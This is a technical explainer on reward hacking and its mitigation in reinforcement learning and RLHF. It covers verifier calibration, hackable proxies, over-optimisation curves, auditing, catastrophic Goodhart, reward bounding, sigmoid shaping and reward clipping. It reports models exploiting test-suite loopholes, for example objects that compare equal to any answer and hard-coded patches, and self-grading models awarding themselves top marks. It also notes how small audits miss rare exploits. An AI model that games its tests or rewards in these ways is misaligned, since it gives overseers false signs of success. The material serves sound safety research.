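A verifier can have a serious weakness and still look reliable on average. Suppose the wrong answer that it accepts 95% of the time makes up only 2% of all wrong answers at first, and it accepts about 8% of the others. Its overall rate for wrong answers is then 10%, as in the first example. The table shows what happens as training makes this answer, the exploit, more common:

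| Stage | Correct | Exploit | Other wrong answers | Average reward | Correct among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60% | 0.8% | 39.2% | 0.58 | 93% |
| Midway | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.66 | 68% |
| Late | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.85 | 21% |

Training has changed the mix of answers but not how the verifier treats each kind. Because of that change, an accepted answer is now probably wrong, whereas before training it was almost certainly right.

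Even if the model isn't exploiting the verifier, the share of accepted answers that are correct depends on how often the model is right. If a verifier makes only random errors, it might accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On problems the model gets right 60% of the time, 93% of the answers this verifier accepts are correct, but on problems it gets right only 10% of the time, half are wrong.

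In theory, training could leave calibration intact. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so for any given prompt, the proportion of correct responses at each score would stay the same. Real training differs from this for two reasons. The highest scores may be so rare at first that nobody has checked how often those responses are correct. A network also learns kinds of behaviour rather than adjusting each response separately. A stock phrase spreads faster than correct answers because the network can learn to use the phrase every time but can't learn to be right every time.

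### Unhackable proxies

A designer might hope to avoid repeated checks by finding a proxy that is safe however hard the agent optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues define such a proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties don't count as disagreements. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, moving to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return.

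Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans:

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen, which is worth more |

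Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless in the second case because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it can cause harm if the robot cleans rooms with some probability. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return and a true return of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

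Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies, then either one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. Any proxy that usefully simplifies the true objective is therefore hackable.

The argument is simplest for agents that can choose a policy at random and then stick to it. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. An agent can mix these two by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy has the same true return as the mixture with some λ = α, and the same proxy return as the mixture with some λ = β. If α and β differed, a mixture with λ between them would have a higher return than the policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the pair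 would be hackable. Therefore α and β are always equal, and the two rewards rank policies the same way.

The full theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It holds for any set of policies that includes all the small variations on one of its members. It still applies if we consider only policies with a nearly optimal proxy return, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that behave differently, including the set of all deterministic ones.

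Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts every disagreement, including those about policies that training would never find, such as one that solves climate change when the agent is learning to wash dishes. In the kitchen example, optimising the proxy still gets two of the three rooms cleaned. The theorem rules out a general guarantee before training, but it doesn't predict how much harm a particular proxy will do.

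### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding definition, based on a base policy such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function is a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero for the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition but calls the base policy the reference policy.

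This definition excludes rewards that never resembled the true objective, and it sets a clear threshold for failure. But a proxy can meet it and still be very wrong about behaviour that the base policy never shows. In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated in normal traffic. When an agent optimised average speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

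The same thing happened in all five of their environments. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and then optimising it made the true reward worse (each row has its own scale):

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward, base policy | True reward after optimising the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | Measures speed, not commuting time | −2,280 | −57,380 |
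| Pandemic response | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language model | Small reward model in place of a large one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Adds reward for a spot where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far a correlation can be trusted. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

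true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the base policy. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same improvement in the proxy is worth less the further the agent has moved to achieve it.

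With a penalty on χ² derived from the bound, the language model reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 with the usual KL penalty. Both figures are for the best penalty strength tried, which a designer couldn't have identified this way without access to the true reward.

### Over-optimisation curves

The language-model test follows a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A large reward model stands in for the true objective, and a smaller one serves as the proxy. In their experiments, the proxy score kept rising with further optimisation, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Skalse and colleagues point to similar curves from Atari games in 2018 and from hand-written rewards in 2022, where the true reward sometimes collapsed suddenly. The design's weakness is that the large reward model is also a proxy. Laidlaw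 and colleagues didn't train on theirs directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

More recent work finds the same curve when a program checks the answers. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. They measured the true objective with a complete test suite that was not used in the reward.

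The average pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86. On the complete suite, it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, the model exploited a loophole in almost two thirds of its attempts. The experiment shows that an executable reward can still be over-optimised, but not how common such loopholes are in real test suites, because Beigi and colleagues left them open on purpose.

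### Checking a proxy on current behaviour

Because calibration changes with the agent's behaviour, a designer has to keep measuring it on fresh responses. One simple test is to sample responses from the current model, sort them by reward, divide them into ten equal groups, and compare the groups on correctness and on features such as length and repetition. The top group matters most because training makes responses like those more common.

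*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this test to explain why on-policy distillation sometimes fails. In this method, a small student model writes responses and a teacher model scores every token. A token's advantage is its log probability under the teacher minus its log probability under the student. The teacher therefore acts as a reward model, although nobody trained it to be one.

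They sorted the untrained student's responses by average advantage for two pairs of models. With a teacher called JustRL-1.5B, the groups with higher advantages contained more correct responses and shorter ones. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, correctness stayed near zero even in the top group, while length and repetition rose from group to group. The outcomes on competition problems matched:

| After training | JustRL-1.5B as teacher | Qwen3-4B as teacher |
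| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's accuracy | 20.9% → 37.1% | 0.2% → 5.4% |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | 16.5% | 99.4% |
| Responses with severe repetition | 0% | 38% |

The training loss fell smoothly in both runs, so it didn't reveal the problem. Checking the teacher's own responses wouldn't have revealed it either, because Qwen3-4B showed no severe repetition and reached the length limit in only 2.1% of them. One possible explanation for the repetition is that once a phrase has repeated several times, both models are almost certain of the next token. The advantage is then close to zero, which is higher than its negative average on ordinary text.

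The rise in length and repetition is better evidence of a bad reward than the low correctness, because a student that solves 0.2% of problems has almost no correct responses to put in any group. Cui and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by training without the responses that reached the length limit. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2% with the same teacher.

Sorting all responses together can also be misleading. If a proxy gives high scores to answers on easy questions, correctness will rise from group to group even when the proxy can't tell good answers from bad ones on any single question. Many training methods compare only responses to the same prompt, so the designer should sort within each prompt too.

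When a check finds that scores no longer match success rates, the designer can recalibrate by replacing each score with its measured success rate. This makes the scores accurate but may not fix the training. In the late stage of the verifier example, 21% of accepted answers and about 14% of rejected ones are correct. Rewards of 0.21 and 0.14 would be calibrated, but the exploit would still receive a higher average reward than honest work. Wang and colleagues describe evaluators as compressing many behaviours into a single score, and adjusting the score cannot separate behaviours that share it. The designer has to add a test that detects the exploit or retrain the reward model on examples of it.

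### Signs that come before visible exploitation

Beigi and colleagues looked for warning signs that appear before a model starts exploiting its reward. At each stage of training, they showed the model the same set of programs, including honest solutions, exploits and ordinary failures. Without showing it any test results, they asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers, and their grades matched human grades in 92% of the cases that people checked.

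The abilities appeared in a consistent order:

| Training step | What passed the researchers' threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 27 | Judging whether a program is correct |
| 47 | Predicting what the tests accept |
| 103 | Explaining how to exploit the tests |
| 164 | Sustained exploitation in the model's own programs |

The answers also predicted later behaviour. Beigi and colleagues compared stages at which fewer than 5% of the model's own programs were exploits. Twenty steps later, the exploit rate was 37% where the model had done well on the questions about exploits and 5% where it had done poorly. About a third of the exploit knowledge that the questions revealed didn't appear in the model's reasoning, so reading the reasoning alone would have missed it.

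A model that can predict the tests isn't necessarily about to exploit them, since good programmers also know what a test suite checks. When the researchers switched the reward to the complete test suite, exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the model's answers about exploits hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the faulty reward, and sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps instead of the original 164. Repairing a reward can therefore stop most of the exploitation without removing what the model has learned about the fault.

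The evidence comes from programming tasks whose loopholes the researchers already knew, and they needed the complete test suite to identify exploits. A designer who doesn't know the loopholes could still ask a model which responses the evaluator would wrongly accept, then check those by hand.

### Auditing without a full answer key

All these checks require knowing which responses are actually good, and designers use proxies because that is hard to find out. But a calibration check needs this information for only a few hundred responses, while training may need a reward for millions. For example, a company whose engineers don't have time to review every patch a coding agent writes can still have them review 100 that passed the tests.

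Cai and colleagues estimated how often a rule-based checker rejected correct answers. They had a small language model recheck a small random sample of the rejected answers, then scaled up the result. Suppose a checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 1,000, and rechecking 100 of the rejected answers finds 12 that are correct. About 120 of the 1,000 rejections are then mistakes. If all the accepted answers are correct, the checker rejects about 120 out of 720 correct answers, or 17%.

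They updated the estimate throughout training and used it to correct the policy updates. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the uncorrected checker for all four models tested. Using a language model to judge every answer worked worse than the checker for all four, and it lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 12.6% before training to 8.7%. An imperfect judge may therefore be more useful for auditing a reward than for providing it.

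This audit covers only rejected answers, so it can't find wrong answers that the checker accepts, which are the ones an agent learns to exploit. The auditor was also a language model, so it may share the agent's errors. To catch exploits, a designer needs an independent audit of responses with high rewards.

The size of the sample limits what an audit can find. If 80 of 100 audited responses are correct, the true rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. That range is narrow enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. Random samples can also miss rare exploits. If 1% of responses use an exploit, a random sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. But if those responses all have rewards in the top tenth, they make up 10% of that group, and a random sample of 30 from it has a 96% chance.

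An audit also goes out of date as the agent changes, so the designer has to repeat it. If the audit's results become part of the reward, the agent can learn to satisfy the auditors too, and the designer then needs a new measure that training doesn't use.

For some objectives, designers can't get even a small reliable sample. Nobody can quickly tell whether an AI therapist's patients will still be well in six months, and experts may miss errors in an argument that is too difficult for them. In such cases, designers can't confirm that the proxy is calibrated, so they should limit how much reward its errors can bring.

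## Bounding a proxy to limit what its errors can earn

Limiting the reward from a proxy's errors matters most for very high scores, because they are more likely than ordinary scores to be mistakes.

Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an error. Quality runs from −3 to 3 and the error is usually tiny, but the model overrates one response in 1,000 by 10 points. This raises the average score by only 0.01, but every response scoring above 5 is overrated. If the reward is the raw score, an overrated response of average quality earns about 10 and the best accurately scored response earns about 3, so training moves the policy towards the errors. If the designer caps the reward at 3, the overrated response earns no more than an excellent one.

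Training adds to the problem because, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes, reward models may score unfamiliar responses too highly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing on a reward model alone. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

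Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested "reward capping" as one of several defences in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In their example, an agent finds a software bug in its reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. A cap would limit that reward to what the best legitimate result would bring. They expect capping to prevent strategies with a small chance of an extreme reward, but not to stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess.

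They also warn that the designer may have to cap the total reward, not the reward per step. If a robot earns a point for each mess it cleans, it can make new messes and clean those too. A cap of 1 point per step allows 1,000 points in 1,000 steps, but with a cap of 20 points in total, the robot earns nothing more after the twentieth mess.

### How a rare error can dominate an unbounded reward

A cap can still be necessary with a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes a certain worthless response once in a billion attempts, and the reward model gives it 10,000 points instead of 0. A new policy copies the reference model except that it writes this response once in 1,000 attempts. Its average reward is 10 points higher, and its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.013. The policy is about as good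 as before, since 99.9% of its behaviour hasn't changed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such policies always exist when the proxy's scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed. A score U is heavy-tailed if

e^(ax) · P(U > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every a > 0

which means that extreme scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve would predict. A tail that shrinks like 1/x³ is heavy, while normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

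The theorem says that for any target M and any ε > 0, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all scores above t to c/t. Each of those scores is at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

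With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises. For c = 10, the divergence is:

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence if P(U > t) = 1/t³ | KL divergence if P(U > t) = e^(−t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain at least 10 points falls almost to zero. With the exponential tail, this construction always needs a KL divergence of about 10, and the minimum for a 10-point gain by any method is about 7.6.

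The result assumes that the average score under the reference model is finite and, for language models, that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does in RLHF. It doesn't assume that the proxy's errors are unrelated to true quality. If true quality has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model is almost no better than that model, whatever its proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

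They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true quality of the best policy rises without limit as the designer weakens the KL penalty, provided quality has no upper limit of its own. This result requires independence. If a scorer is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones, the highest scores go mostly to middling responses that were overrated by chance.

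They found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. One reward model's scores for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, although its results on random text were less clear. When they searched for text with extreme scores, the highest they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13.

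The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so worse errors may exist. No finite set of texts can have a heavy tail, but a single huge error can do similar damage, as the 10,000-point response shows. The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the over-optimisation Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured came instead from errors that depended on quality. Their result is therefore more useful as an argument against relying on the KL penalty alone than as an explanation of past failures.

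A light-tailed or bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily than KL does. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this limits how much reward a policy can gain within a fixed divergence.

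### What a bound guarantees

When every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy can raise its average reward only by moving probability from responses with lower rewards to responses with higher ones, and the average rises by at most the amount of probability moved. A response that appears once in 1,000 attempts can therefore add no more than 0.001 to the average.

The share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another is their total variation distance, TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that TV is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

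d ≤ TV ≤ √(KL/2), so KL ≥ 2d²

A gain of 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.02, and a gain of 0.5 requires at least 0.5. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the same inequality to rewards between −B and B and gets a maximum gain of √(2B² · KL). Subtracting 0.5 from a reward between 0 and 1 puts it between −0.5 and 0.5, so B is 0.5 and the formula gives the bound above.

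Mroueh calls bounded rewards unrealistic because most reward models end in a layer that can output any number. But a designer can bound that output afterwards, which also makes cheating easier to detect. If a policy raises its average reward by 0.2 entirely through cheating, at least 20% of its responses must be cheats, and a random sample of 30 will almost certainly include one. By contrast, the policy that gained 10 points from a single overrated response wrote it once in 1,000 attempts, so a sample of 30 has only a 3% chance of including it.

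The guarantee is much weaker against a cheat that is already fairly common. Suppose the reference model cheats in 1% of its responses, cheating earns 1 and everything else earns 0.5. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so it cheats about 60% of the time. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always cheats earns the most, even though the reward is bounded.

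### The sigmoid of a centred score

A hard cap treats all scores above it alike. A smoother method is to pass the score through the logistic function, also called the sigmoid, which flattens gradually towards 0 and 1. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose the reward

σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the reward model's score for the new response and r_ref is its score for a response by the starting model to the same prompt. They average this over up to ten reference responses, but found that one was enough.

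Under the usual formula for reward models, the reward is the predicted probability that people prefer the new response to the reference response. Increasing the new response's lead from 0 to 2 points raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.88, while increasing it from 4 to 10 points adds less than 0.02.

To compare this with other methods, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses a critic. A language model then judged the results against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10. After one pass through the data, the results were:

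| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Clipped to the running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Standardised by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Min-max: rescaled to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
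| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

The raw score kept rising while the responses became useless. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one model trained on raw scores produced a nearly meaningless series of technical and aerospace terms.

The raw-score model collapsed partly because of the settings. This comparison used a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005, and in a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Averaging the weights of five reward models was also effective, giving a win rate of 60.7% without a bound on the score.

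Fu and colleagues also checked whether the predicted preference probabilities were accurate. The probabilities tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, but less closely above that. This helps to explain why the sigmoid works. Any further lead can add at most 0.2 to the reward, while the raw score keeps growing at the same rate.

The shape of the curve matters as well as its limits. One alternative used a steeper sigmoid, centred 3 points above the reference score. The reward stayed below 0.05 until a response's score led the reference by 2 points, and exceeded 0.95 when the lead reached 4. The model learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward, even though the reward was capped at 1. Nearly all the increase in reward came at leads where the reward model's scores no longer tracked quality well.

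### Why a moving limit failed

The clipped reward was also bounded throughout training, but the model trained on it did as badly as the one trained on raw scores. Fu and colleagues don't explain why. In a separate experiment, they capped the score r at a fixed ceiling, min(r, 5), which substantially reduced reward hacking over two passes through the data. Lowering the fixed ceiling had a similar effect to strengthening the KL penalty.

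The likely explanation is that the clip's ceiling rose with the scores. Suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 1. If training raises the mean to 3, the ceiling rises to 4. A response with a score of 4 would have received a reward of 1 at the start, but now receives 4. Higher scores therefore never permanently stop bringing higher rewards. With a fixed ceiling of 5, training no longer favours higher scores once nearly all responses score 5 or more. The centred sigmoid is also fixed, because its reference responses come from the starting model, which doesn't change.

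Two other results partly support this explanation. Standardising by the running mean, which sets no limit, failed in the same way. The min-max method, which has moving limits too, did well at first, but its win rate fell during a second pass through the data, while the sigmoid's stayed high. Min-max's early success may have come from a stronger effective KL penalty. If the scores have ranged over 20 points, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 turns a one-point improvement into 0.05, so the penalty counts for 20 times as much.

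The logarithm of the sigmoid has a fixed ceiling of 0 but no floor, and training with it still lowered the win rate below the starting model's, so a fixed ceiling may not be enough on its own. Training with the clip's limits frozen at their initial values would directly test whether their movement caused the clip's failure.

### Smaller effects under group-relative training

Fu and colleagues then compared the sigmoid with raw scores on a second dataset, using four base models. With PPO, the raw score led to reward hacking or collapse on three of the models, while training with the sigmoid stayed stable on all four. For one of these models, two of the researchers judged 200 pairs of responses and preferred the trained model's response 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

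The effect was smaller under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no critic and compares responses to the same prompt:

- Gemma2-2B was stable with either reward.
- Gemma2-9B showed mild reward hacking late in training with both.
- Llama3.1-8B fell from a win rate of about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores. With the sigmoid it also declined, but only to about 0.62.
- Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with raw scores, ending at 0.84 compared with 0.81.

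Fu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the sigmoid helps mainly by keeping the critic stable. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which can undo the flattening. Suppose four responses have leads of 6, 7, 8 and 9 points. Their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.997 and 1, but after GRPO's rescaling the best response has an advantage of +0.91, compared with +1.34 using raw scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fu and colleagues' version of PPO also rescales advantages, though across a batch rather than within each group.

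Even where the sigmoid helped, it wasn't always the best option. On Llama3.1-8B, direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, reached a win rate of about 0.74. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid barely raised the best win rate reached during training. It mainly kept the model near its best for longer, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less. They tested only dialogue and left reasoning tasks to future work.

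### What a bound can't fix

Bounding a reward limits how much a model can gain by cheating, but the model can still cheat to get the maximum. The self-grading models had a bounded reward and gave themselves the highest grade. A rubric, or checklist, also has a maximum score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something and 8.6% was for avoiding something. Training raised the share of inclusion items that responses satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance items they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With rubrics weighted this way, a model can gain reward by adding material without improving the response to the same degree.

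Limits can also hide outcomes that really are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is heavy-tailed because markets sometimes produce huge gains and losses. Suppose a designer clips its daily reward to between −$1,000 and $1,000:

| Strategy | True daily average | Clipped daily average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earn $500 every day | $500 | $500 |
| Earn $1,000 on 99 days out of 100 and lose $1 million on the other | −$9,010 | $980 |

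The ruinous strategy scores higher under the clipped reward. The same problem would arise with a self-driving car if a collision should carry a penalty of 500,000 points but the designer clipped it at 50. One collision every 50 km would again be acceptable under the car's reward. Clipping does less harm when the raw number was never the true objective, as with points in Atari games.

A ceiling on a proxy has a similar drawback if it is too low, because the agent stops improving once most of its responses reach it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy on high-quality responses determines the results of training. This supports limiting a proxy that makes errors at the top of its scale, but if the proxy is accurate there, a ceiling can discard the most useful distinctions it makes. A designer can look for the score above which higher scores no longer predict better responses,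 and start to flatten the reward there. Fu and colleagues' figure of 0.8 comes from one reward model and one set of responses, so it isn't a general setting.

Some methods correct the high scores instead of flattening them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* fine-tunes the reward model to give conservative scores, and policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one. Baldo and colleagues have a language model examine responses during training and write penalties for bad behaviours that the reward model seems to reward. This allowed longer training and improved results on outside benchmarks. The method can distinguish an excellent response from an exploit with the same score, but only if the language model recognises the exploit.

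Bounds are easier to justify for secondary components, because the designer knows how much those should matter. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a bonus for varied responses but caps it at a preset limit and gives it only to correct responses. For the coding agent, the designer could cap the length penalty at 0.2. A patch of 30,000 tokens would then lose 0.2 points instead of 3. The honest attempt that mostly fails would earn 0.20, which puts it just above the do-nothing patch at 0.19 instead of below it. But the hard-coded patch would still earn more than the genuine fix (1.15 versus 1.00), because capping the length penalty doesn't stop a fake solution from passing the tests.

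## Scaling and clipping so that large rewards do not dominate learning

Very large rewards can disrupt training even when they contain no errors. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) shows this with Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball. A2C, a standard method with a critic, scored 0.99 with the normal rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 didn't change the best policy, but A2C's score fell to 0.002, about as low as acting at random.

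### How the size of a reward enters an update

A critic usually learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and the return:

loss = ½(G − V(s))²

Following the slope of this loss, each update changes the critic's weights by

learning rate × (G − V(s)) × ∇V(s)

where ∇V(s) describes how the estimate responds to each weight. The policy's update has the same form:

learning rate × (G − V(s)) × ∇log π(a | s)

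*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) points out that both updates therefore grow in proportion to the returns. The effect is stronger in the critic's earlier layers, where doubling the returns eventually quadruples the updates, as *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows. This happens because the error doubles, the last layer's weights double to match the larger returns, and the update multiplies the two.

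A large reward can cause an update large enough to undo what a network has learned. A lower learning rate can compensate if every reward is too large by the same factor, but no single rate suits them all if a few are large and the rest are small.

Suppose a batch contains 100 actions, of which 50 earn nothing, 49 earn 1 and one earns 1,000. With the batch average as the expected score, the advantages are:

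| Reward | Raw rewards | Raw rewards, divided by their spread | Rewards clipped at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10.49 | −0.11 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −9.49 | −0.10 | +0.5 |
| 1,000 | +989.51 | +9.95 | +0.5 |

With raw rewards, the update discourages the actions that earned 1 almost as strongly as those that earned nothing. These distortions average out over enough batches, but each batch still produces a large step in a partly random direction. Dividing the rewards by their spread makes the step smaller without changing the relative weight of each action. Clipping restores the difference between rewards of 0 and 1, but the best action no longer stands out from the others.

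### Clipping rewards in Atari games

Atari games prompted much of the work on this problem because their scores vary so widely. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives maximum scores from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one agent, DQN, to learn seven games with the same settings. During training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. Later versions clipped each reward to the range from −1 to 1:

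clip(r) = max(−1, min(1, r))

For whole-number scores, the result is the same. Clipping limited the size of the errors in the updates, which made it easier to use one learning rate for every game. DQN outperformed earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping prevented the agent from telling rewards of different sizes apart. In Ms. Pac-Man, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost between 100 and 1,600. After clipping, each is worth 1, so an agent has no reason to chase a ghost if it can eat two pellets in the same time. The agent maximises the number of times it scores instead of its total score. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations in the game, and that clipping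 hides this information from the agent.

Clipping also leaves returns unequal across games, because returns depend on how often rewards arrive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100, while a reward of 1 every 500 steps gives an average return of about 0.2.

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still trains its Atari agent on rewards of −1, 0 and 1, but it reports results in raw game points. These scores at least show whether training on the simplified task led to good play.

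### Adaptive normalisation with PopArt

Instead of clipping, van Hasselt and colleagues proposed learning the scale of the returns during training. Their method, PopArt, keeps running estimates of the returns' mean μ and spread σ. The network produces a normalised value n(s), and the critic's estimate is

V(s) = σ · n(s) + μ

Training moves n(s) towards (G − μ)/σ, which usually stays within a few units of zero whatever the game's scores. Each new return G updates the statistics:

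μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βG

ν′ = (1 − β)ν + βG²

σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²)

Here ν is the running average of the squared returns, and β sets how quickly the statistics change.

Changing μ and σ would also change every estimate the critic has already learned. Suppose n(s) = 3, μ = 0 and σ = 1, so V(s) = 3. If the statistics move to μ′ = 10 and σ′ = 5, the same network output now means 25. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights w and bias b at the same time:

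w′ = (σ/σ′) · w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

The output becomes (3 − 10)/5 = −1.4, and 5 × (−1.4) + 10 is still 3.

In a small experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues showed why preserving the network's outputs matters. They trained networks to output numbers up to 1,023, but made every thousandth target 65,535. Without normalisation, the best learning rate was a tenth of PopArt's, and the network hardly improved between the large targets. Normalising without preserving the outputs allowed faster learning, but each large target spoiled the estimates of the small ones. PopArt learned quickly without spoiling those estimates.

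PopArt also limits the effect of a surprising return, because the normalised target can never exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, which is just under 100 when β = 0.0001. If the returns so far have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 1, a sudden return of 1,000 becomes 99.5 and one of 1 million becomes just under 100. But the return of 1,000 also raises σ to about 10, so ordinary returns then count about a tenth as much, and it takes about 46,000 more of them for σ to fall back to 1.4.

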